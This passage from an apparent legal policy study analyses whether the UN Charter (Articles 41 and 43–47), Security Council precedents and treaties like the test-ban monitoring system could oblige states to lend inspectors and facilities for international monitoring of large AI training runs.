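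Before the Security Council calls for troops from a country outside the Council, Article 44 requires it to invite that country to take part in the decisions on how to use them. Levin (2024), in *A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter*, a Harvard Law School study, interprets this as a right to vote, because the Charter adds the words "without vote" where it lets outsiders only join a discussion. It is unclear whether the required majority would rise with the number of voters. If four contributors joined the fifteen members and the threshold stayed at nine, nine votes could carry a decision against ten. The contributors would have no veto, so the Council could send a country's soldiers on a mission that country had voted against. Levin notes that a state could negotiate an opt-out for deployments it objects to, though each opt-out would make the supply of troops less reliable.

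Article 45 requires members to "hold immediately available" national air-force contingents for joint action in emergencies. At the San Francisco conference in 1945, Australia objected that the article left out land and naval forces. Britain replied that the wording only emphasised how quickly aircraft can respond, and the United States added that special agreements could create other rapid-response forces. Australia withdrew its objection on condition that the committee's report recorded both interpretations. The size and readiness of the air contingents also depend on the special agreements, so members have never had to hold any aircraft available.

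Under Articles 46 and 47, a Military Staff Committee made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff or their representatives helps the Council plan the use of force and is responsible for the strategic direction of any troops the Council receives. The Charter leaves questions of command to be worked out later.

The example clause on AI avoids the main gap in Article 43 because it puts the twenty inspectors, the testing cluster and the 72-hour deadline into the treaty that parliaments ratify, so a state would owe something definite from the day it joined. The disadvantage is that governments that cannot agree on the numbers would have no treaty. In 1945 the drafters reached agreement on the Charter by postponing the subject of armed forces. Levin's explanation for the postponement is that the Soviet Union and the Western allies already disagreed about it.

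### The quarrel over equal contributions

In February 1946 the Security Council asked the Military Staff Committee to study Article 43 from a military point of view. A year later it asked the committee for basic principles by 30 April 1947. The committee met the deadline with a report of 41 draft articles, 25 of which the five delegations had agreed on. *Article 43*, the United Nations' official account of practice under the article, prints the report's text with notes on what happened to each part.

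The agreed articles cover most of what a standby force needs. States were to offer existing units from among the best trained and equipped in their regular forces. The permanent members would provide most of the troops at first. A country that could not supply troops could meet its obligation with facilities and other assistance, and no country would be urged to enlarge its forces to contribute. Each contributor would maintain reserves of people, spare parts and ammunition at the level set in its special agreement. Contingents would stay under national command until the Council called on them, then come under its control. Even then they would keep their own commanders, who could communicate directly with their governments on all matters.

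The Council provisionally adopted all 25 articles in June 1947, but then failed to agree on Article 11, which concerned the permanent members' own contributions. The Soviet Union wanted these to be equal in overall strength and in composition. China, France, Britain and the United States wanted "comparable" contributions, so that one country might send mostly ships and another mostly infantry. China had no aircraft carriers, so under the Soviet rule the United States could not have offered any unless the Council made an exception.

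The Soviet delegation objected that unequal contributions would give some states an advantage. According to Levin, the United States replied that requiring equal contributions would make it harder to obtain them from smaller countries, which could never match the permanent members. The two sides also disagreed about where the forces would be located and for how long.

| Question | Soviet text | Rival text |
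|---|---|---|
| Contributions of the permanent members | Equal in overall strength and composition | Comparable overall, with different mixes of land, sea and air forces (China, France, Britain, United States) |
| Location before a call | Within the contributor's own frontiers, except in former enemy states | Anywhere the contributor has a legal right of access (China, Britain, United States) |
| Withdrawal after an operation | To home territory within 30 to 90 days, unless the Council decides otherwise | As soon as possible, on dates the Council sets (China, France, Britain, United States) |
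| Bases and rights of passage | Only under further specific agreements with each state | A general guarantee covering passage and available bases, plus specific provisions (China, Britain, United States) |

The Soviet Union took its position on locations because it feared that the Western powers would use UN forces at overseas bases to encircle it. The dispute over taking back pledged forces did not follow Cold War lines. China and France wanted states to be able to do so for self-defence and in "national emergencies", while the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States refused. AI negotiators would face the same problem, because a government would want its best inspectors at home during its own AI emergency. The example clause lets a state keep its inspectors only after an armed attack or natural disaster on its territory, so a serious AI incident there would not qualify.

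The Council last discussed the report on 15 July 1947, but officials in Washington were still working on the American offer two months later. Ridgway (1947), in *Memorandum by the United States Army Representative*, told the army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, that Secretary of State Marshall wanted the proposed numbers justified well enough to convince the American delegation to the General Assembly that the proposals were reasonable. The item remained on the Council's list of pending business until 1997.

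The historian Jonathan Soffer, whom Levin cites, explains the failure differently, arguing that states did not want to give up control of their armed forces. The two explanations are compatible, because a government that distrusts the body in charge has good reason to argue about shares. The agreed articles on command show how much control the delegations meant to keep.

The example clause on AI requires twenty inspectors from every state, which is close to the Soviet principle of equality, and the American objection applies to it. A small country without large data centres would struggle to recruit and train twenty people who can read data-centre logs. Comparable contributions would be more practical, with some states supplying inspectors and others computers, transport or money. But someone would then have to decide how many inspectors a testing cluster is worth, and the permanent members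 could not settle the equivalent question about ships and infantry.

### Later attempts

In November 1950, during the Korean War, the General Assembly recommended that the Security Council find ways to apply Article 43 as early as possible. According to the United Nations, the Council did not consider the recommendation.

A more serious attempt followed the end of the Cold War. Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali recommended that the Council start negotiating special agreements as one way to strengthen international security, and the UN's Special Committee on Peacekeeping endorsed his recommendation. Levin counts at least six supportive states, including Italy, Singapore, Tanzania and, most prominently, Russia. One commentator suspected that Russia mainly wanted to restrain American power. The United States and Britain did not publicly support the idea, and by the end of the 1990s the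 Council had taken no direct step towards negotiations.

The United States also needed Article 43 less than it had expected in 1945. In the Gulf War of 1991 it led a coalition with the Council's authorisation, and it opposed placing the allied forces under the Military Staff Committee. A special agreement would have committed American troops in advance in return for help the United States could already get by asking its allies. A country that leads in AI might likewise see little reason to commit inspectors in advance if it thinks its own agencies and a few partners can find out what it needs to know.

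Levin suggests that the Council could still begin negotiations by a procedural vote, which the permanent members cannot veto. But a permanent member could dispute that the vote is procedural and then veto the decision on that question. Even if talks began, each state would have to agree to its own terms and ratify them, and any permanent member could veto the eventual call for forces.

### Whether the articles have lapsed

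Levin provisionally concludes that Articles 43 to 47 remain in force despite eighty years of disuse, after considering the possible grounds for arguing that they are no longer law.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not apply directly to the Charter, because its Article 4 limits it to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them. But its rules on breach, impossibility and changed circumstances largely reflect customary law, though none fits the Charter's Article 43 well.

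- Consent: the parties can end a provision if all of them agree, but there is no public evidence that UN members have even consulted one another about it.
- Material breach: the duty to open negotiations falls on the Council, which is not a party to the Charter. One might answer that states sitting on the Council share responsibility for its inaction, but the other parties would still have to agree unanimously to end the articles.
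- Impossibility: the obstacle must be permanent, and the cooperation of the early 1990s showed that political divisions can ease.
- Changed circumstances: the change must be one that the parties did not foresee. The drafters foresaw disagreement between the great powers and postponed the special agreements because of it.

A better argument for lapse is desuetude, the loss of legal force through long disuse. In its more widely accepted version, the conduct of all the parties must imply that they agreed to end the provision. The best evidence of such an agreement is the Council's practice of authorising coalitions of willing states instead of negotiating special agreements. Levin replies that the African Union also uses such coalitions, even though it has created its own standby force. This is weak support, as Levin partly concedes, because a regional organisation's practice cannot settle the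 meaning of the Charter. *Certain Expenses* provides a better answer. If the Charter lets the Council act without special agreements, a coalition is another way of using the Council's powers and does not contradict Article 43.

Some scholars accept another version, in which a new customary rule displaces the old provision. This would require states to believe that Article 43 no longer binds them, and Levin found none that had claimed so. Several took the opposite view in the 1990s, and UN members rejected a 2004 proposal to abolish the Military Staff Committee. The committee has never commanded any forces. It met 33 times in 2023, mostly to review peacekeeping, and since February 2024 the Council's elected members have had a standing invitation to its meetings.

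The case for survival is therefore good, though it has little practical effect. The Council could negotiate special agreements now without amending the Charter, but nobody can make it do so, and the Charter gives no court the final say over the Council's duties.

Until special agreements exist, Article 106 of the Charter requires the five permanent members to consult one another, and other members where necessary, about joint action on the UN's behalf. It does not require anyone to supply troops. The General Assembly rejected a draft resolution that recommended using Article 106.

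### Certain Expenses

Without special agreements, the UN relied on troops that members volunteered. In 1956, after the Suez crisis, the General Assembly created an emergency force to supervise the ceasefire in Egypt, and in 1960 the Security Council authorised a much larger operation in the Congo. Several members, including the Soviet Union and France, refused to pay for one or both. In December 1961 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the costs were "expenses of the Organization", which Article 17 of the Charter allows the Assembly to divide among all members.

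One argument against payment was that Article 43 of the Charter sets out a special procedure for funding peace and security, through agreements between the Council and each contributor, and that the Assembly could not bill members without such agreements.

The International Court of Justice rejected the argument and found by nine votes to five that the costs were expenses of the UN, according to its summary. Its main reason was that neither operation was enforcement action. The force in Egypt entered with the Egyptian government's consent and had no mandate to compel a withdrawal, so Article 43 did not apply. The court added that the argument would have failed even if the article had applied, because nothing in the text requires a contributor to bear all its own costs and states could hardly foresee every expense in an agreement made long in advance.

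The court also refused to accept that the Charter had left the Council "impotent in the face of an emergency situation" because no special agreements had been concluded. It said the Council must be able to "police a situation" even when it does not take enforcement action against a state. Supporters of a UN role in AI could quote this passage, since monitoring dangerous training runs is closer to policing a situation than to fighting a war.

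But the case concerned payment for the forces in Egypt and the Congo, and the court did not hold that any state had to send soldiers. The governments that sent them had volunteered. The opinion was also advisory, and the Soviet Union and France continued to withhold payments.

The General Assembly can oblige UN members to share the cost of an operation, but not to lend staff. An AI body within the UN could use this money to hire its own inspectors, so it would not have to wait for governments to release theirs. Even during the dispute, in 1961, a working group of fifteen states agreed without opposition that the UN's regular budget should cover investigations and observation operations to prevent possible aggression. The inspectors would still need permission to enter a country, since the International Court of Justice noted that the Assembly can set up bodies to investigate and observe,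 but that their use depends on the consent of the states concerned.

### Volunteers and standby registers

The Council still obtains troops by asking for them. In 2023 it authorised a security mission to Haiti, open to any state that notified the Secretary-General it would take part. Levin counts three enforcement operations that the Council authorised against the will of a government or a party to the conflict, in Korea, Kuwait and Libya, and states that volunteered their forces fought all three. Contributors also have less influence than Article 44 would give them. In July 2024 none of the seven largest contributors to UN peacekeeping had a seat on the Council, so none could vote on the missions in which its soldiers served.

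Negotiating separately for each mission takes time, so the UN has tried several times to have states prepare in advance. In its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, the General Assembly recommended that every member keep units within its armed forces that could promptly serve the UN. Each state could still follow its own constitutional procedures and use the units in self-defence. The recommendation did not oblige any state to have such units.

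In the 1990s the UN Secretariat set up standby arrangements, under which governments told it which troops and equipment they might provide. Every government kept the right to refuse a request. Laegreid wrote in a chapter on peacekeeping in Rwanda that the arrangements gave the Secretariat a clearer overview of what was potentially available but did not guarantee that states would commit troops.

Rwanda became the best-known test of these arrangements. The Council had authorised a small mission there in October 1993 to help carry out a peace agreement. In April 1994 extremists began murdering the Tutsi minority and moderate Hutus, and killed ten Belgian peacekeepers in the first days. The Council cut the mission, then decided in May to expand it to 5,500 troops. Nineteen governments had troops on standby with the UN, and all reportedly declined to send any. The additional troops took months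 to arrive, and by then the killers had murdered hundreds of thousands of people.

None of the nineteen governments broke a promise, because none had promised to accept a request. They may have refused for reasons such as the danger, the cost and a lack of interest in Rwanda. A register can only solve the problem of not knowing what each government has.

A binding clause might not have produced the troops either. The example clause lets a state refuse if a deployment would expose its inspectors to serious physical danger. Applied to soldiers in Rwanda, that exception would have excused all nineteen states. Data centres are usually safer, but a government that wanted to keep inspectors out could create a threat, or fail to protect them from one, and so give other states a lawful reason not to send them. The clause would be stronger if the international body, or a small panel, decided whether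 the danger was serious enough to justify a refusal.

In the Security Council's January 1995 debate on the Secretary-General's *Supplement to an Agenda for Peace* (1995), a speaker recalled three presidential statements the Council had issued in 1994 on peacekeeping, standby forces and consultation with contributors. Such statements could encourage governments to register more troops, but they did not make their pledges binding.

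In 2015 the UN replaced the standby arrangements with the Peacekeeping Capability Readiness System, a register in which UN staff assess the units that governments offer and grade them by how well prepared they are. At the highest grade, the government pledges to deploy the unit within 60 days of a request. These assessments give the UN better evidence that a unit exists and can do the job, and they would be worth copying for AI inspectors, whose skills go out of date quickly. However, the government still decides whether to deploy, and 60 days would be far too slow for the large AI training runs that the example clause targets.

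Unlike the UN, the African Union has taken steps to set up a force on call. In 2002 its members adopted a protocol that created a Peace and Security Council, an African Standby Force and a military staff committee. Levin describes this system as modelled on Article 43 of the Charter. The force consists of contingents from five regions that stay in their home countries until the union needs them. However, the Council has continued to rely on coalitions of interested states instead.

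The African case suggests that a legal basis and prepared units are not enough if political leaders prefer to choose their partners for each crisis. Leaders may prefer a coalition because its members join willingly and can agree on the mission before deploying. An AI body might likewise be tempted to ask a few friendly governments for inspectors instead of calling on every state. It would probably get inspectors sooner, but the suspected state could then dismiss their findings as the work of its rivals.

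### Whether "assistance, and facilities" could cover AI monitoring

Under Article 43, members undertake to provide not only soldiers but also the "assistance, and facilities, including rights of passage" necessary for maintaining international peace and security. Someone applying the existing Charter to AI could argue that inspectors are assistance and that a secure testing cluster is a facility.

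The wording of Article 43 supports this view, because it defines what members owe by its purpose and does not contain the word "military". The 1947 drafts partly support it too. Under Article 14 of the Military Staff Committee's report, which the Council provisionally adopted, a country other than the five permanent members could meet its obligation with facilities and assistance alone if it was unable to furnish armed forces. France has already argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The International Court of Justice found nothing in Article 43 that limits the Council's discretion in negotiating special agreements, although it was discussing their financial terms.

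The context, however, suggests that by "assistance" the governments of the 1940s meant what an army needs when it fights abroad. The neighbouring articles deal with the use of force, air contingents and military command, and the body that advises the Council on them consists of chiefs of staff. The court's examples of "assistance" were transporting forces, maintaining them in the field, and supplying arms and ammunition. In the 1947 report, the title of the chapter on assistance and facilities ends with the words "for Armed Forces", and the chapter's draft articles are about bases and passage.

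The system in Articles 42 to 47 also starts too late for AI monitoring. It begins to operate once the Council has found a threat to the peace and decided that milder measures are inadequate, but monitoring would have to start much earlier, to find out whether there is a threat. A special agreement could perhaps cover experts who accompany a military operation against an illegal data centre, but routine reports on chips and electricity every 90 days would be harder to include.

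The narrower reading better reflects what the drafters intended. But the dispute might matter less in practice than in theory. A special agreement needs the consent of both the Council and the contributing state, and if both accepted that "assistance" included AI inspectors, few others would have a reason to challenge them. The court also observed in *Certain Expenses* that each UN organ must, at least at first, determine its own jurisdiction. The broad reading could not be used to compel an unwilling state to supply inspectors, because that state could decline to sign.

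Potential contributors might also dislike the terms of supplying capacity under Article 43. Article 44 gives a right to participate in decisions only to states that provide armed forces, so a country that lent twenty inspectors and a testing cluster would have no right to help decide how they were used. The capacity would go to the Security Council, so an independent AI body would have to ask the Council for it or become one of its subsidiary organs.

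No single state can block a call under the example clause. The biggest change under Article 43 would be that a call would need a Security Council decision, which the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France could veto. The United States and China have the companies and data centres that such a body would most need to watch, and each could block any call for inspectors to examine its own.

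## What the Security Council can order without a special agreement

Under Article 43 of the United Nations Charter, a state owes the Security Council forces only if it has agreed to provide them. For measures short of armed force, the Council can use Article 41, which lets it bind all members without their further agreement. It rarely did so during the Cold War, but since 1990 it has imposed embargoes, set up criminal courts and required every country to change its terrorism laws. Article 41 might also cover AI monitoring, since checking a data centre does not take soldiers. There is good precedent for ordering states to provide records, open their sites and stop exports, but no clear case in which the Council compelled a state to lend staff or equipment to an international body.

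### From a threat to a binding order

The Security Council must make the same finding under Article 39 to order non-military measures as it must to use force, according to the United Nations' *Actions with Respect to Threats to the Peace, Breaches of the Peace*. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, and courts have mostly let the Council decide what counts as one. Wood and Sthoeger (2022), in *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force*, quote the UN's tribunal for Rwanda, which held that judges could not objectively weigh the social and political factors behind that decision.

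A threat to the peace does not have to involve fighting. The Council applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in 2014, and to the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in general ten years earlier. It could therefore find that unmonitored AI training runs above a certain size threaten the peace, even if no model had yet caused a disaster. France argued in September that AI falls within the Council's responsibility, which lends some support to this reading.

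Once it has made that finding, the Council can choose measures under Article 41, which mentions cutting trade, transport and communications only as examples. Under Article 25, members have agreed to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Because only decisions bind, the verb in each paragraph of a resolution matters. "Decides" creates a duty, whereas "urges", "encourages" and "invites" normally do not. "Calls upon" is usually non-binding too, though Wood and Sthoeger note that the ICJ has accepted it as the language of a binding decision in some contexts.

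Article 48 allows the Council to order all members to act, or only some. The Council could, for example, order the Netherlands alone to stop exporting lithography machines to a violator. Members must also carry out the Council's decisions through the international agencies they belong to, which would let the Council work through an AI body that already existed. A country that suffered economically from an export ban would have a right to consult the Council under Article 50, but no right to compensation.

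Article 49 comes closest to a general duty to help, since it requires members to "join in affording mutual assistance" in carrying out the Council's measures. A government could argue that this covers lending inspectors to a neighbour that lacks them. But the article does not specify who owes what to whom, so it would be hard to show that any particular state had broken it. The United Nations' *Article 49*, an official survey of practice over a short period in the mid-1950s, found no decisions that required treatment under the article.

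Article 103 gives obligations under the Charter priority over obligations under other treaties. After Britain and the United States accused two Libyan officials of blowing up an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, Libya argued that a 1971 aviation treaty entitled it to try the men itself. In 1992 the Council ordered Libya to hand them over, and the ICJ declined to protect Libya's claimed rights under the treaty because the Council's order appeared to prevail. On this basis, a state could not cite a trade agreement to refuse a Council order to stop chip exports.

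The Council can also turn another organisation's request into an order. The IAEA had asked Iran to suspend its uranium enrichment, and in July 2006 the Council made the suspension mandatory under Article 40, which covers temporary measures. Iran did not comply, and the Council imposed sanctions five months later. An AI body could likewise ask a state to pause a suspicious training run and go to the Council if the state refused, but the run would probably finish before any sanctions if they took as long as they did for Iran.

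### Whether monitoring escapes the consent requirement

If lending inspectors falls under Article 41, a state would have to lend them as soon as the Council ordered it, even if its parliament objected. The article's wording permits this reading because it covers any measure "not involving the use of armed force". Article 2(5) also obliges members to give the UN "every assistance in any action it takes" under the Charter.

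A state that wanted to keep its inspectors at home could reply that Article 43 specifically covers "assistance, and facilities" and requires an agreement for them. If the Council could demand the same things under Article 41, that requirement would be pointless. The state could add that a government normally carries out Article 41 measures through its own officials, at its own borders and banks, and that sending experts abroad to work under someone else's direction is a larger demand.

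This reply fails if "assistance, and facilities" means only support for armed forces, which is the more likely reading. Article 43 would then not apply to AI inspectors, and a state could not use it to refuse an order to send them. If the phrase does cover AI inspectors, a special agreement could include them, but a reluctant state could argue that the Council cannot require them without one. Supporters of a UN role in AI would therefore weaken their case under Article 41 by arguing for the broad reading of Article 43.

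The Council can reasonably claim that the Charter lets it order AI monitoring and require states to lend staff for it. The claim is stronger for records than for staff, because the Council has often ordered states to collect and hand over information.

### Orders to legislate and collect data

The Security Council can order governments to share what they know. It did so in resolution 1373, which it adopted unanimously seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The resolution ordered all states to make the financing of terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets. It also required them to warn one another of attacks by exchanging information, and to help with one another's criminal investigations, including by obtaining evidence. However, an order to share information is as hard to enforce as a treaty duty to supply intelligence.

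In 2004, Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. States also had to account for related materials, secure them and control their export. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to register large clusters of chips, control their sale and report on both. That would cover the reports the example clause requires every 90 days.

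Thirteen years later, in resolution 2396, the Council ordered states to build new monitoring systems against foreign terrorist fighters. Governments had to make airlines hand over passenger data, develop the ability to analyse it, and set up systems to collect biometric information such as fingerprints. Wood and Sthoeger report that negotiators argued about the technology and its cost for developing countries, but assumed that the Council had the legal power to act. The resolution is a useful precedent for AI because much of the information came from private companies. However, each government kept the new systems and their staff for its own use.

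### The duty to help the Yugoslav tribunal

In 1993 the Council set up a criminal court for the wars in the former Yugoslavia, known as the ICTY. The first person it tried, Duško Tadić, argued that the Council had no power to create a court. The tribunal's appeals chamber rejected the argument in 1995, holding that Article 41 covers not only measures that states carry out but also those the UN carries out through its own organs, if it has the resources. By that reasoning the Council could create an AI inspectorate, but it would still have to find the inspectors.

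The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) had no police, so its statute obliged all states to arrest suspects and hand over evidence. Croatia contested this duty after a judge ordered it to produce documents in the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. In 1997 the ICTY's appeals chamber ruled that the tribunal could issue binding orders to any UN member, including countries that had taken no part in the wars. It also rejected Croatia's claim that a state may withhold documents simply by invoking national security, because the statute contained no such exception. An AI body would need a similar ruling or an explicit clause against such an exception, because governments would often have security reasons to withhold chip records and satellite images.

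The judges limited what the tribunal could demand. An order had to identify specific documents, explain their relevance, avoid placing an undue burden on the state, and allow enough time to comply. A request for hundreds of documents could be too burdensome. If the Council gave an AI body only a general right to cooperation, and judges interpreted that right the same way, the body could ask for the logs of a suspected training run but perhaps not for regular reports on every data centre in a country. The Council would have to order such reports expressly. The tribunal's investigators also had to work through the national authorities in most countries, although they could inspect sites directly in the former Yugoslavia, where officials might have been involved in the crimes.

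The tribunal could not punish a state that disobeyed. It could only make a formal finding and report it to the Council, and it had done so five times by the time of the Blaškić ruling. The Council usually responded with a statement by its president. The tribunal eventually accounted for all 161 people it had indicted, but the last arrest did not come until 2011. Much of the pressure on states came from outside the UN. For example, the European Union delayed membership talks with Croatia over a missing general.

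The resolution that set up the tribunal also contains the best evidence on lending staff. In it, the UN Security Council decided that all states "shall cooperate fully", but only urged them to contribute funds, equipment and services, including expert personnel. The Council adopted both paragraphs together, so the difference in wording was almost certainly deliberate. Some governments lent investigators and lawyers, but no state had to.

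### What the Council demanded from Iraq and requested from others

The Iraq inspections are the closest precedent for a body that searches an unwilling country for hidden technology. After Iraq's defeat in Kuwait in 1991, the Council made a ceasefire conditional on Iraq agreeing to give up its weapons of mass destruction and longer-range missiles. A UN commission and the IAEA were to check that it did so. In resolution 1441 of November 2002, the Council ordered Iraq to give inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any site and to let them interview people in private.

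The Council demanded much less of other countries. In 1991 it encouraged them to provide as much assistance as possible in money and in kind. In 2002 it requested their full support, including information about Iraq's programmes and suggestions of sites to inspect. It imposed one firm duty, in 1996, when it approved a system requiring countries to notify the inspectors of exports to Iraq that could have both civilian and military uses. That system is a good model for reports on AI chip sales, because the exporter's records can expose purchases that the buyer has concealed.

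Governments voluntarily lent the first UN weapons inspection commission in Iraq many of its inspectors and much of its equipment. The United States supplied a U-2 surveillance plane, and Germany provided helicopters. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi leadership, which seemed to confirm Iraq's accusations of spying. The commission that replaced it employed its inspectors as UN staff and paid them from Iraqi oil revenue. AI inspectors lent by the United States or China would face the same suspicion, and people would also worry that they might take commercial secrets home.

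An order to admit inspectors did not guarantee access either. Iraq repeatedly obstructed the inspectors, and none worked there under the Council's weapons mandate between December 1998 and November 2002, though the IAEA made limited visits to check declared nuclear material.

Other resolutions also combine firm orders with softer requests for help:

| Resolution | What the Council ordered | What it asked for |
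|---|---|---|
| 1540 (2004), weapons of mass destruction | All states to pass laws and control sensitive materials | Help for states that lacked the expertise or money to comply |
| 2118 (2013), Syria's chemical weapons | Syria to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access | Personnel, technical expertise, equipment and money |
| 2177 (2014), Ebola | No supply of medical capacity | Field hospitals, laboratory services and trained staff |
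| 2270 (2016), North Korea | All states to inspect cargo going to or from North Korea through their territory | Information about how states carried out the sanctions |

The Syrian case shows that requests can work. Denmark and Norway sent ships to carry the chemicals away, and the United States destroyed the most dangerous ones on a specially equipped vessel. The cargo inspections show how far the Council will go in commanding a state's officials. Those officials had to spend time and money on searches, but they worked at home and under their own government.

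The Council may have the power to order states to lend staff, even though it has never done so. It may not have needed to, because the governments that push for an inspection often have the experts and are willing to send them. Unwilling governments would probably send their weakest people if ordered to help. But a state that refused an order to supply twenty AI inspectors could fairly argue that members never understood Article 41 to allow such orders, because the Council has for decades asked for this kind of help without requiring it.

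### The objection that the Council is not a legislature

Orders to register AI chips would apply to every country indefinitely, and critics object that the Council has no authority to make general law of this kind. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, traces the Council's turn to general lawmaking to resolution 1373. He argues that even the Council's most ambitious earlier measures, such as drawing borders and setting up tribunals, responded to a conflict in a particular place. Musmeci (2023) similarly describes most of the resolution as general measures that the Council imposed on all states.

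The objection to the Council making law rests on consent, because a treaty lets each state refuse. Resolution 1373 removed that choice by taking several of its main duties from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that had not yet entered into force. Fifteen governments thereby bound all the others, and the five with a veto could block any rule that went against their own interests. In an October 2004 debate, countries including Brazil and Costa Rica expressed unease about the Council acting as a "world legislator". The following year, India wrote to the Council that it could not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified.

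Sijie Wang, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, denies that resolutions 1373 and 1540 gave the Council legislative powers. Wang argues that political changes have made any expansion of such powers impossible, and that the Council has largely avoided resolutions of this type in the past decade because of its experience with resolution 1540. The 2017 resolution on passenger data is at least a partial exception, though it only added to existing duties on terrorism.

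Wood and Sthoeger defend the Council's power, arguing that the Charter does not confine it to one country or crisis at a time and that a threat such as terrorism can be global and constant. They consider it irrelevant whether a resolution is called "legislative", because the legal test is whether the Council has found a threat to the peace and stayed within the Charter and the most basic rules of international law. They add that states have complained about the burdens of such resolutions without challenging their legality. Wood's time as legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, which has an interest in a strong Council, may have influenced this view.

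The tribunal's judges similarly described the Council as acting "as a legislator" when it adopted the tribunal's statute, according to *Functions and powers*, a collection of rulings from the IRMCT, which took over the tribunal's remaining work. This helps the defenders only a little, because the statute concerned one region and its wars.

The defenders of general orders have the better legal case, since nothing in Articles 39 or 41 limits the Council to particular conflicts and states have tolerated general orders for 25 years. That practice is less reassuring for AI, because almost every government wanted to be seen to oppose terrorism after September 2001, whereas many want more AI chips and see them as ordinary commercial goods. An order to one country to stop a particular training run would avoid most of the objection to general orders.

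The Council has occasionally gone further and brought an agreement into force without a state's ratification. Lebanon signed an agreement with the UN on a tribunal for the murder of its former prime minister Rafik Hariri, but political deadlock prevented ratification. In 2007 the Council brought the agreement's provisions into force anyway. In theory, it could do the same for a country that had signed an AI standby treaty but could not get it through parliament. But the Lebanese prime minister had asked the Council to act, and few governments would ask it to bypass their own legislature. The Council has been more cautious in other cases. Even after Iraq's defeat, it only invited the country to ratify the convention against biological weapons.

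Wood and Sthoeger consider the Council's dependence on member states the most important limit on its power. African governments demonstrated this in the dispute over the Lockerbie suspects. In June 1998 the Organisation of African Unity announced that its members would stop applying the sanctions on Libya unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a third country. The two permanent members agreed to a Scottish court in the Netherlands, and Libya handed over the men. An order to supply AI inspectors would be even easier to defeat, because each state could send nobody. Courts can also obstruct compliance, as in the European Union's Kadi case, but their rulings don't change a state's obligations under the Charter.

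### The veto and the North Korea panel

The permanent members can veto measures under Article 41 as well as a call for forces, although by long practice an abstention does not count as a veto. Article 27 of the Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII. The United States and China could therefore use the veto to protect their own data centres or an ally's. They could also block a general AI resolution to keep the Council out of the field, and Kratsios's speech in September suggests that the current American government would do so.

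The Council can act quickly when its permanent members agree. In 1990, it demanded Iraq's withdrawal from Kuwait on the day of the invasion. It could therefore conceivably issue an AI order against a country with little support on the Council, although such a country is unlikely to have the largest data centres.

The Council's agreement can also end after monitoring has begun. In 2009 the Council created a panel of experts to help monitor its sanctions on North Korea. The panel gathered evidence of smuggling, cyber theft and weapons sales. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining. The panel closed at the end of April. Russia wanted a time limit on the sanctions. The United States and its allies accused Russia of trying to hide its purchases of North Korean weapons.

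The sanctions remained binding on every state, but the Council had lost the experts who monitored them. In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea, Japan and Britain, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, on which a UN panel with a Russian member would have found it hard to agree. Volunteer states thus replaced a good part of the lost monitoring capacity within a year. However, the team consists entirely of the United States and its partners, which makes it easy for Russia and North Korea to dismiss its findings. It can use satellite images, shipping data and its members' intelligence, but it has no right to enter any site. A similar team for AI could track chip shipments and power use, but would have no right to inspect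 data centres.

The panel was vulnerable because the Council had to renew it every year. Resolution 1373 has no end date, so its duties continue unless the Council votes to change them, and any permanent member can veto a change. The Council used the veto in a similar way in its 2015 resolution on the Iran nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany triggered this mechanism in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

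An AI resolution could work the same way, with inspections starting automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to stop them. The permanent members would still have to agree to this at the start. They accepted it for Iran, whose nuclear programme all five wanted to limit, but would be much less likely to accept it for their own data centres.

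## Treaties that already oblige states to supply capacity

Some international rules already oblige states to supply experts and equipment, although the Security Council usually only requests them. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, 89 countries are to host monitoring stations or laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to prepare help for a member threatened with poison gas, and a 1986 convention covers help after nuclear accidents. A European Union regulation fixes how many border guards each country must lend. Results have been very uneven. The test-ban network is more than 90% complete, but over half of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have never offered anything under its article on assistance.

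### The test-ban monitoring network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and its International Monitoring System exists to detect them. The full network would have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations monitor shock waves in the ground, sound in the sea, very low-pitched sound in the air, or radioactive particles and gases in the air. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which shares it and its own analysis with the signatories. A protocol to the treaty lists the facilities by place and type, so each host government knows what it has to accommodate.

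The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) builds and runs the network. By the end of 2025, it had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories and had not started work on 13 stations, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The treaty is not in force because it lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it requires. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but continued to host its stations.

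States can bridge such a gap by applying all or part of a treaty provisionally, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states otherwise agree to it. The provisions then bind them much as if the treaty were in force. Unless the states have agreed otherwise, any of them can stop applying the treaty provisionally by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

Breaking these interim duties can be expensive. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but the treaty applied provisionally to signatories as far as their own laws allowed. In 2014 arbitrators found that Russia had broken the treaty by expropriating the oil company Yukos, and ordered Russia to pay the former shareholders about $50 billion. Dutch courts upheld the awards after years of argument about what Russian law allowed. A government that provisionally applied an AI standby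 treaty should therefore expect to be held to it, and its parliament might object that it had not yet voted on the treaty.

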